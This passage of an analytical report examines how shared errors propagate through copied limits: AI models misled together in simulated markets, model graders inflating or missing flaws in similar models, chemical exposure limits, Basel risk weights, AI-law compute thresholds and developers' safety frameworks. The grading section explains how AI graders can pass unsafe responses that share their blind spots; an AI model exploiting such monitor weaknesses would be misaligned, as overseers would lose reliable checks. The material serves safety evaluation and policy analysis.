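Model errors can do more harm when deployers use models to make decisions than they do on a benchmark. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of that gap may come from models correctly ranking unsuitable applicants low.

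*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 market scenarios. It removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remainders were correlated between models. The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, and whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models could remove only about half of the variation in the remainder, because averaging does not cancel the variation that models share. For the same reason, averaging a thousand correlated thresholds barely improves on averaging a few. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, however, so the evidence for the link with capability is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide.

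They then simulated a market in which the asset's true value jumped twice. Some of the traders were copies of a single model and the rest traded at random. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose. In another version, every AI trader also read commentary each round claiming the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders in this version were AI models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

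Ross and colleagues built this correlation into the experiment by giving every trader the same false commentary and telling each one to act on the lower value, so the simulation can't show how often models would be misled together in practice. It does show that similarity between models can help when their shared information is right and do great harm when it is wrong. Permissions that let agents act without approval could have the same weakness. If many deployers use similar models and rely on the same source of information, one false report could lead all their agents to take the same harmful action, even if each deployer set its approval rules independently.

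### When a model grades the test

Shared errors affect thresholds more directly if developers use AI models to grade safety tests. A grader without an answer key has to compare each answer with its own, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a grader is right on 80% of the questions and the model it grades is right on 50%, with both right on 45% and both wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of that 15%, the grader will score the model at 50%, which happens to be correct. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as the average pair did on Helm, the score rises to 54%.

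Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models that were less accurate than the grader, especially if they came from the same company. Goel and colleagues looked for a similar bias in written answers, using nine models as graders and 39 as candidates. One grader, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a Meta model at 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. After allowing for the candidates' accuracy, all nine graders still favoured candidates that resembled them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores. To test that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable.

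For safety thresholds, the direction of the error depends on the test. If a grader overrates what a model knows about biological weapons, the developer may apply safeguards earlier than necessary. But Kim and colleagues also found that graders underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they reject correct answers to questions they get wrong. A developer that uses an older model to grade a more capable new one could therefore miss that the new model has crossed a threshold. And when the test is whether a model behaves safely, a grader that shares the model's blind spots may pass unsafe responses.

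*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this risk for a given pair of models. Researchers would plant flaws from an independent source and compare the share the grader misses with the share it misses in the other model's own work. Suppose a grader misses 10% of the planted unsafe answers but 25% of those produced by the model under test. The ratio is 2.5, where 1 would indicate independence. If the model gives unsafe answers 4% of the time, 1% of all its answers will be unsafe and undetected, rather than the 0.4% expected from the grader's miss rate on planted answers.

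A different company is not necessarily an independent check, because it may license the same model as the developer or use one trained on much of the same public data. Such a company could still meet an established engineering standard, which treats a reviewer as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer.

Researchers have measured correlated errors between programs and between models that judge one another. But according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, nobody has yet measured them across the whole process when one family of models builds, defends and tests the same software. Adding a human reviewer may not restore independence, because a person who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt its mistakes.

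## Limits copied between regulators: workplace chemicals, banks and AI

Experiments on copying end within hours, so they can't show how long a shared mistake lasts once it becomes a rule. Regulators, however, have kept some shared limits in force for decades. Three kinds of shared limit have a history that outsiders can follow: the concentrations of chemicals that workers may breathe, the capital that banks must hold, and the definitions that determine which AI models and harms a law covers. Regulators mostly copied the chemical limits from an American list, negotiated the capital requirements with one another, and both copied and negotiated the AI definitions.

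### How one list became law in many countries

Scientists have proposed limits on workplace chemicals since 1886, when K. B. Lehmann published the first one based on measurement, according to Henschler (1984). The most widely copied list comes from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which, despite its name, is a voluntary organisation with no formal ties to the US government. In 1946 it published a table of maximum concentrations for about 130 substances, which it later renamed threshold limit values. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines them as concentrations to which nearly all workers may be exposed, day after day over a working lifetime, without adverse effects.

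West Germany adopted the list in 1955, and many other governments followed over the next two decades. Schenk, Hansson and colleagues (2008), in *Occupational exposure limits*, compared 18 lists and noted that every country represented except Estonia and Poland had started from the American list. Officials also used the numbers in national air pollution policy during the 1980s, as Robinson and Paxman (1992) examined in *The role of threshold limit values in U.S. air pollution policy*.

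In the United States, a 1970 law created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and let it adopt existing standards quickly. OSHA did so in 1971 without public hearings or comment (ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, 1992, a summary of a later court case). This made almost all of the ACGIH's 1968 list enforceable.

OSHA had a practical reason to copy limits. Between 1971 and 1989 it completed only 24 standards for individual substances through its full procedure. At that rate, it would have needed about 320 years to cover the 428 substances it reviewed together in 1989. A borrowed limit may also be much better than none, and before 1971 no federal limits applied to American industry in general.

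The 1989 review is harder to defend on those grounds. OSHA again relied mainly on the ACGIH's list. It left out 42 substances for which the government's own research institute, NIOSH, had recommended limits, solely because the ACGIH had not set any. This is close to herding in the strict sense, since OSHA set aside evidence it had because the organisation it was copying had not acted.

### What the copied numbers reflected

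Governments that copied the ACGIH's list could not always see the evidence behind its limits. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, read the published justifications for its limits on almost 600 substances. Unpublished communications from companies were important for 89 of the limits and the only basis for another 15. They asked for copies but could locate far less than half of this material, some of which had only been communicated by telephone. When German officials reviewed their list, which had grown out of the American one, they concluded that less than 10% of the limits rested on sufficient animal tests and field experience.

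In the early 1970s, the ACGIH's committee added representatives of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, who became responsible for limits on some of their employers' own products. Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts official who had long served on the committee, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits "much above the action levels used in their own plants". These in-house limits were private signals, which companies apparently didn't publish for fear of regulation and lawsuits. In the cascade model, followers can assume that earlier choices were sincere, but a government that copied the committee's limits might have copied limits looser than the ones the companies used themselves.

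Two lead compounds used in petrol show how little evidence could change a limit. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's foremost medical expert, told the committee's chairman that he would not have men work at the limit "for any reason whatever", although it was "being adopted on a worldwide basis". Kehoe wanted the committee to withdraw the limits quietly, not tighten them. The committee instead asked industry for data and announced that it was considering a reduction. On 1 April 1968 a DuPont scientist reported that workers exposed above the limit had lead levels not much above normal. The committee met over the next two days and raised both limits, doubling one of them. Castleman and Ziem found no written report from the scientist and concluded that he had probably reported by telephone.

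Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, compared the ACGIH's limits with the studies it had cited for them. For the 1976 list, they found usable measurements of both exposure and harm for 158 groups of people and 70 substances. Among people exposed at or below the limit, 17% had suffered adverse effects. For substances that irritate the eyes, nose or throat, the figure was 53%. For the 1986 list, the overall figure was 14%.

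These percentages are rough. Most groups had only about ten people, and some of the effects were no worse than an intolerable smell. One group of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl makes up over 40% of the 1976 total. Without that group, the share affected rises from 17% to 27%.

Across the substances in the 1976 data, people exposed to many times the limit were hardly more likely to suffer harm than people exposed to a fraction of it. But in the 1986 data, the exposures that studies reported accounted for 61% of the variation in the limits, and a typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that many limits reflected exposure levels that industry had already achieved. Some of the correlation could instead have arisen because factories controlled exposures to meet existing limits.

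Herbert Stokinger, a former chairman of the committee, replied to the critics that in more than forty years there had been no serious harm where exposures stayed at or below the limits. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the limit for benzene had been cut from 100 parts per million (ppm) to 10, and the limit for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5. Stokinger had also argued in 1968 that long industrial experience made large safety margins unnecessary, and that they led to "wasteful over-engineering". This is a reasonable argument for a limit that balances health against cost, and the ACGIH acknowledged in the 1940s that its limits did so. But a regulator that assumed the limits were based only on health would have misread them.

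Companies' choices about what to report could also have made the limits looser. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo that called it particularly important to report data where the company thought a limit "too low". In the basic cascade model, errors are as likely to be too strict as too loose. If companies send evidence mainly when a limit costs them money, more of the errors will be too loose, and everyone who copies the list will copy that bias.

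### Who corrected the limits first

Governments with their own procedures sometimes tightened a limit years before the ACGIH did, as these cases from Castleman and Ziem's 1988 study show.

| Substance | Earlier correction | ACGIH limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dimethyl sulfate | West Germany, 0.01 ppm, 1971 | 0.1 ppm, 1977 |
| Vinyl chloride | United States, 1 ppm, 1974 | 5 ppm, 1977 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Britain, 2 fibres per cubic centimetre, 1969 | The same, 1980 |
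| Inorganic lead | United States, 0.05 mg per cubic metre, 1978 | Still 0.15 mg in 1986 |

Castleman and Ziem chose lead and seven carcinogens for close study, so their cases don't represent the whole list. Egilman and Reinert go further on asbestos. In *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, they argue that the ACGIH's guideline was known to be inadequate when it was first proposed. But for hydrogen sulphide, the ACGIH recommended considerably lower limits than two European committees that had read nearly the same studies, and *The Scientific Basis for Occupational Exposure Limits for Hydrogen Sulphide* finds no clear reason for the difference.

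The exposure limit for vinyl chloride, which is used to make PVC plastic, was corrected slowly at first and then quickly. Animal tests published in 1961 found effects at 100 ppm, and the ACGIH's committee later proposed cutting its limit from 500 ppm to 50. In 1966 the chairman met 50 company representatives, heard that 50 ppm might be too low, and put off the change. OSHA then made 500 ppm the legal limit. In 1974 the public learned that workers had died of a rare liver cancer and that animals had developed similar tumours at 50 ppm. OSHA cut its limit to 1 ppm the same year. The industry met the new limit and soon began growing again.

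Strong public evidence can therefore overturn a copied limit quickly, as the cascade model predicts. But the model also predicts that a modest finding is enough, and in this case a published warning from animal tests did not overturn the limit. The industry's quick compliance suggests that existing exposures had been a poor guide to how far companies could reduce them.

Copying caused a different problem for OSHA when it tried to update hundreds of limits at once. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, challenged its 1989 standard, according to Judge Fay's opinion for the appeals court. In July 1992 the court held that the evidence did not support the standard and struck down all of it. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the ruling removed limits for hundreds of substances "whether or not they were of concern", and that the court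 should have kept the ones nobody had challenged. OSHA went back to enforcing the earlier limits in March 1993, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*.

The 1989 standard left the limits for 51 of the 428 substances unchanged and did not consider another 168 substances that already had limits (OSHA, 1993). Most of the changes it did make were reductions. Because OSHA issued the limits together on borrowed evidence, good and bad ones depended on the same legal argument, and they all failed when it did. The ACGIH could revise its list every year, but the limits copied into American law stayed largely unchanged.

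### How far the copies drifted apart

Schenk and colleagues compared 18 lists covering 1,341 substances. Only 25 substances were on every list, and all 25 had been on the ACGIH's table in 1946. To compare strictness, the researchers divided each limit by the limit for the same substance on a reference list and took the geometric mean of the ratios, so that a limit twice as high and another half as high would cancel out. Most lists averaged between 0.28 and 0.41, and the ACGIH's averaged 0.35. Poland's list was the strictest, at 0.23, and OSHA's was the loosest, at 0.61. OSHA's limits were about 2.7 times as high as Poland's on average.

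So the country that copied the list into law most completely ended up with the loosest limits, and one of the two that hadn't started from it had the strictest. This is too little to show that copying made the difference, since Estonia, the other country that hadn't started from the list, was in the middle. Strict limits also aren't necessarily well enforced. But the comparison does show that limits with a common origin can diverge. Finland's list gives concentrations that the Finnish authorities consider harmful, yet these were lower on average than the concentrations presented as acceptable in 14 of the other 17 lists.

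Some governments have since moved back towards a common list. The European Union sets binding limits, which member states may tighten but not loosen, and indicative limits, which they must consider but may exceed. In *Are occupational exposure limits becoming more alike within the European Union?*, Schenk, Hansson and colleagues (2008) found that national limits had moved closer to the EU's over about ten years, even though only five of the EU's 105 limits were binding at the time.

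For 88 substances on which the lists differed, the EU's limit matched the highest on 47 and the lowest on only 19. Countries that moved towards the EU's limits could therefore end up with looser ones than before. Schenk and colleagues worried that few agencies might be left to pioneer stricter limits and better methods. They also saw benefits in common limits, which avoid duplicated work and stop countries from competing for industry by offering less protection.

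They could not say whether countries had copied the EU or had reached similar limits for their own reasons. Convergence is also far from complete. *Occupational exposure limits for reproductive toxicants*, by Schenk, Ho and colleagues, found that limits for the same substance could still vary widely between lists.

### What a Basel risk weight does

Bank supervisors negotiated their common limits. In 1988 the Basel Committee, which then brought together supervisors from a dozen rich countries, agreed on how much capital international banks must hold. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The basic rule was

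required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent or invested

The risk weight is a percentage meant to reflect how risky an asset is. The table applies the rule to $100 million of four assets. The weight for mortgage securities is the one American regulators used from 2002 for the top-rated slices of a loan pool, which take losses last.

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital needed for $100 million | Amount that $8 million of capital supports |
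|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $8 million | $100 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million | $200 million |
| Top-rated mortgage securities | 20% | $1.6 million | $500 million |
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 0% | Nothing | No limit |

Suppose a bank earns $1 million a year on $100 million of company loans and $300,000 on the same amount of mortgage securities. Its return on capital is 12.5% on the loans but almost 19% on the securities, so it has a reason to prefer the securities even though they earn less. If the securities then lose 2% of their value, the loss exceeds the capital held against them. Every bank that holds these securities with only the minimum required capital will have the same shortfall.

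Critics of the Basel rules argue that common risk weights pushed banks into the same assets before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks did respond to the weights. The American insurer AIG disclosed that by the end of 2007 it had written $527 billion of contracts protecting others against losses on loans and securities, and that $379 billion of these served to reduce capital requirements for banks, mostly in Europe. But most of AIG's losses came from the other $148 billion.

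Banks under the same rules also made very different choices. The economists Isil Erel, Taylor Nadauld and René Stulz estimated that the typical American bank held a trivial amount of top-rated securities of this kind, while some large banks' holdings exceeded their core capital. Banks that actively created such securities tended to hold more of them. Canadian banks used the Basel weights too, and none failed in 2008, but Canada also capped a bank's total assets relative to its capital, regardless of the assets' weights. The weights probably made mortgage securities more attractive, especially where no such cap applied, but they don't explain why banks' holdings differed so much.

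### Common rules against a race to the bottom

The Basel negotiators had been trying to prevent a different problem, that banks with lower capital requirements could undercut their foreign competitors. After several Latin American governments stopped repaying their debts in the early 1980s, the US Congress pressed for banks to hold more capital. American banks objected that Japanese competitors could lend while holding less. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in January 1987, which put pressure on other countries to join, and the wider agreement followed in 1988.

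Large banks in the Committee's countries held capital worth 9.3% of their risk-weighted assets in 1988 and 11.2% in 1996. This rise fits the view that a common minimum let supervisors raise requirements without putting their own banks at a disadvantage. The evidence is limited, though, because a bank can also raise its ratio without adding capital, by shifting to assets with lower risk weights.

More than a hundred countries that were not on the Committee later adopted the rules its members had negotiated, much as governments had copied the ACGIH's list. A government outside the Committee might have had good reasons to do so, such as reassuring foreign lenders, but it had no part in deciding whether the weights suited its own banks.

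Supervisors corrected some of the weights fairly quickly after the crisis exposed them. In July 2009, less than a year after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Committee doubled the weight for top-rated securities built from other such securities from 20% to 40%. In 2010 it agreed on a limit on total borrowing that does not depend on the weights. Individual countries could move faster, because the Basel rules are a minimum. Switzerland imposed much higher requirements on its two largest banks before the end of 2008.

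The zero weight for government bonds has lasted longer. In March 2012 Greece cut the face value of its privately held bonds by more than half, which caused ruinous losses at Cyprus's two largest banks. EU rules still gave a zero weight to bonds that euro-area governments issued in their own currency. The Committee reviewed the treatment of government debt and announced in December 2017 that its members had not agreed on any change. Governments borrow more cheaply when banks need no capital to lend to them, so correcting the error required the consent of parties that gained from it. Sharing the weight made it harder to correct, although banks and national supervisors remained free to be more careful.

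### Computing power as a legal threshold

Legislators need a way to decide which models an AI law covers, ideally before anyone trains them. They have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

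That model would fall between the two best-known legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Toh and Jain (2026) describe both in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A developer can contest the EU's presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

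The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations began as a placeholder. The executive order told the Department of Commerce to define which models should be subject to reporting, and applied 10²⁶ only until the department did so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department replaced the number. By then California's legislature had used 10²⁶ in a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The legislature used it again in Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶.

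The matching wording is strong evidence that California copied the order. It doesn't show herding, because legislators may have chosen a number companies already knew to make compliance easier. The EU's negotiators agreed on their threshold about six weeks after the order appeared. It used the same measure but was ten times lower, so they copied at most the measure, not the number.

Thresholds set at different levels can still produce correlated errors if they rely on the same measure. Toh and Jain call compute a coarse measure whose link to capability shifts as training becomes more efficient, and they would use it only as a floor. If efficiency triples every year, capabilities that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both the EU and American thresholds. Both thresholds would loosen at the same rate. The largest new models would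 probably still exceed them, because developers have also been using more computing power, but smaller models that match the abilities of older ones could fall below them.

There is no evidence yet on whether sharing the measure will speed up or delay its correction. In September 2026, Toh and Jain still gave 10²⁵ as the EU's threshold. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It must consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose. These requirements could help a better measure spread if a regulator elsewhere finds one. But if every reviewer waits for another to act first, the old measure could remain in use even though they all doubt it.

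### Fifty people or a billion dollars

New York has adopted California's figures for catastrophic harm, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 people instead of 50. The governor, Kathy Hochul, then agreed with legislators to bring the act closer to California's law. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists both states' laws with the same figures. A wish for uniform rules explains the match better than herding does, because New York adopted the number openly, as part of a negotiated change that made its threshold for deaths and injuries stricter.

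Aligning the two laws also gives them the same gaps. Anterola and colleagues point out that California counts property damage from a single incident, not the total over a year. They cite the FBI's 2024 count of 859,532 internet crime complaints, with losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. If AI doubled those losses through many small frauds, none of the increase would count as catastrophic unless about 52,000 average cases formed a single incident. Legislators may have wanted this, since other laws deal with fraud, but if the single-incident test is a mistake, it will affect both states.

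Companies have also begun to use the definition outside the states that wrote it. OpenAI included the figures in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it uses for both California and the EU, although the AI Act's definition of systemic risk contains no number of deaths or dollars. OpenAI's version gives 50 "fatalities" as only one example of severe harm and does not mention serious injuries. The framework's definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, a list that comes from California's statute.

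### When the law refers back to industry

Some AI rules require developers to consider what others in the industry do. Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The developer doesn't have to adopt them, but it has more to explain if it departs from them. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with methods that reflect the state of the art.

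A legal reference to the "state of the art" could have a different effect from a reference to "industry consensus". A single developer that invents a better test may advance the state of the art, much as the tugs with radio receivers in *The T.J. Hooper* showed what was possible, but it can't change an industry consensus until enough others agree. A reference to consensus therefore offers more protection to developers that stay with the group.

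References can also become circular. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it draws on "industry best practices", and other developers can then cite the framework as an example of those practices. A regulator that counts each document as separate support for a limit makes the same mistake as a naive follower in a cascade. Something similar happened with workplace limits. The ACGIH often set them near the exposures that industry had reported, regulators made them law, and manufacturers facing lawsuits argued that their products were safe because exposures had stayed below the limit.

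The EU's code of practice also lets a developer skip some requirements, such as certain independent evaluations, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or have been on the market before the code, and the developer must know enough about how it works. In practice, this mostly means comparing a new model with the developer's own earlier ones, because a company rarely has enough information about a rival's.

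Comparing a new AI model with one already assessed saves effort when the first assessment was sound. If that assessment missed a danger, every later assessment that relies on the comparison may repeat the mistake. More comparisons would not reveal the error, because each would start from the same flawed result. Someone would have to repeat the original tests or discover the danger once a model was in use.

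## How similar the AI developers' thresholds are, and why

AI developers agree more about which dangers need a threshold than about where to set it. The table compares the thresholds of three leading developers, including both of OpenAI's levels, High and Critical.

| Hazard | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
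| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. A second threshold covers replacing the rare experts needed for novel weapons. | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the engineering work without people. | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
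| Cyber | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal. | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. | High: is like giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could automate any of Google's AI research teams at a comparable cost. |

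The OpenAI column may soon be out of date. Constantin reported that the company announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, and said the document no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The developers' thresholds differ most on cybersecurity. Anthropic's previous policy listed cyber operations as a hazard but left the threshold undecided, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the third version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills, but the policy doesn't tie any result to stronger safeguards.

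Smaller or later adopters differ more. Microsoft grades each hazard on four levels. Meta starts from a catastrophic scenario and asks whether its model would uniquely enable that scenario. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and the coding company Magic rely much more on benchmark scores than most others, while Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA published frameworks without capability thresholds.

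### Shared headings, different levels

METR, the research organisation that compiled *Common Elements*, counted which features appeared in the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

| Feature | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
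| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Eleven of the twelve also covered biological or chemical weapons, but only six explicitly covered automated AI research. Part of this similarity comes from the Seoul pledge, which asked companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The count also includes only whether a feature is present, so a vague condition for halting development is counted the same as a firm one.

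The developers' thresholds are most similar for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found slight variations on a single threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The Forum called this an emerging consensus, but it based the brief on discussions among the same companies and outside biosafety experts, so the six thresholds are not six independent findings.

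In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues found that developers had set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that these thresholds differed substantially in scope and precision. Companies also often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. These findings are compatible with the Forum's, because the Forum looked for a common question, while Anterola and colleagues asked whether companies would answer it in the same way.

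Developers' thresholds for biology might not match. Every threshold the Forum examined uses a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each developer must decide what the word means. Developers also measure the help a model gives against different alternatives. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic in May 2025 compared it with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon compares it with whatever else is publicly available.

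Suppose a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 4% with those of 2023, 9% with today's public tools and 12% with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance by six on OpenAI's baseline (2021) and by three on Anthropic's (2023), but by only 1.3 on Amazon's (today's public tools). If all three companies counted a doubling as significant, OpenAI and Anthropic would add safeguards and Amazon would not.

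A baseline that moves with the market can also miss gradual change. If six successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by a third, none looks alarming compared with the one before it, but together they make success 5.6 times as likely. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, though the Forum worries that it could become too rigid as other risks and defences change.

The companies' inconsistent labels for attackers add to the confusion. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft would probably call the same person "medium-skilled", since its example of that term is someone with a science or engineering education. DeepMind describes attackers by their resources rather than their expertise. The companies' thresholds could therefore differ on whether they cover a well-funded beginner or an expert with little money.

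In cybersecurity, OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model is likely to add. Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High threshold and DeepMind's single threshold roughly equivalent, but note that a model could reach High without reaching DeepMind's threshold. A model reaches High as soon as it can automate attacks on well-defended companies, but DeepMind could still conclude that it would add little harm, for example because criminals already have equally good tools.

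These differences make it less likely that all three developers will misjudge the same model in the same direction. They also make it more likely that at least one developer's threshold will be too loose, which matters more for a weakest-link risk. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for that reason.

### What nearly every framework leaves out

If every developer omits the same thing, comparing the headings of their frameworks may not reveal the mistake. In December 2025 a team led by Lily Stelling of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%.

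The gap between 35% and 52% means that developers could learn a good deal from one another. The remaining 48% represents what none of them had yet done. Stelling's team found three omissions in nearly every framework: a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, the capabilities at which it would pause development, and a systematic search for dangers nobody had thought of.

The second omission is consistent with METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, because METR included promises to stop if safeguards prove inadequate. Under the stricter scoring, such a promise counts only if the company also says which capability would make its safeguards inadequate.

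Copying could explain the omissions, since a company that starts from a rival's framework will tend to omit the same things. But each omission also has a cause that would affect a company working alone. Estimating the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is hard for everyone. A published figure for acceptable deaths would be embarrassing and perhaps useful to an opponent in court, and a specific threshold for a pause could be expensive. Separate programming teams made the same errors on the hardest inputs, and developers working separately may similarly omit the hardest parts of a framework.

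The scores depend on the criteria the scorers chose, and they rate documents, not conduct. A company could manage a risk well without describing how, or describe a procedure that it doesn't follow. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months that explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, but its policy still gives no figure for acceptable risk.

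Developers don't all omit the same hazards. In METR's list, only DeepMind and NVIDIA covered the manipulation of people. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but dropped it in April 2025. If manipulation turns out to be a serious danger, most developers will have missed it, but DeepMind may have relevant tests and safeguards that others could adopt.

### Looking for copying in the research threshold

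If developers are copying one another, their thresholds should move towards a visible leader's even without new findings. The threshold for automated research is a good place to check for this, because all three companies have revised it and some versions contain numbers.

| Date | Developer | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Conducts AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double computing efficiency |
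| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Could significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Automates the work of an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerates the growth in effective computing power |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, or automates any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost |
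| March 2025 | Anthropic | Separates its two conditions, the higher being two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Separates High from Critical, which now includes a fivefold acceleration over 2024 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates progress compared with historical rates, with no figure |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of progress |

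By March 2025, both DeepMind and Anthropic were using a doubling of overall AI progress as a threshold. DeepMind had started with a tripling of progress in algorithms alone. The two thresholds may be almost the same, so the change is not clear evidence that DeepMind moved to match Anthropic.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold advance overall. Doubling the rate of progress makes the yearly advance 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress therefore doubles the overall rate when the two inputs contribute equally. DeepMind could have made this change without looking at anyone else's number.

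OpenAI's April 2025 revision set the threshold at a fivefold acceleration when both rivals used a doubling, which is evidence against simple copying. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, objects that this would let about three years of progress accumulate before the threshold applied. At five times the normal rate, that takes about seven months, during which a developer progressing at twice the normal rate would gain only 14 months' worth. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generation of models or saying how many months "several" means. However, a superhuman research scientist would also meet OpenAI's threshold, even without the fivefold acceleration.

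All three companies settled on the same kind of measure, the rate of AI progress compared with a past period. They may have copied the measure while choosing their own numbers, as the EU did when it adopted the American measure of computing power but set a lower threshold. Anterola and colleagues think a single minimum based on the rate of progress would fit all three companies' wording.

DeepMind's and Anthropic's thresholds are the closest in wording. DeepMind's February 2025 threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of any research team at comparable cost. Anthropic's threshold previously referred to a single entry-level researcher. Its current policy describes AI that can fully automate the work of "large, top-tier teams", and to meet the threshold the AI must be able to replace Anthropic's research staff at "competitive costs". Anthropic may have borrowed from DeepMind,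 but it had an independent reason to mention cost, because a model that costs a hundred times as much as the people it replaces would hardly speed up research.

The biological thresholds contain similar clues. In October 2024 Anthropic referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and in April 2025 OpenAI defined a novice as someone with a "basic relevant technical background". OpenAI also stopped including nuclear and radiological weapons in this threshold that month, and Anthropic did the same in the third version of its policy. DeepMind still includes them. OpenAI and Anthropic could have copied each other, but the similarities could also come from their discussions of thresholds within the Frontier Model Forum and the experts they both drew on.

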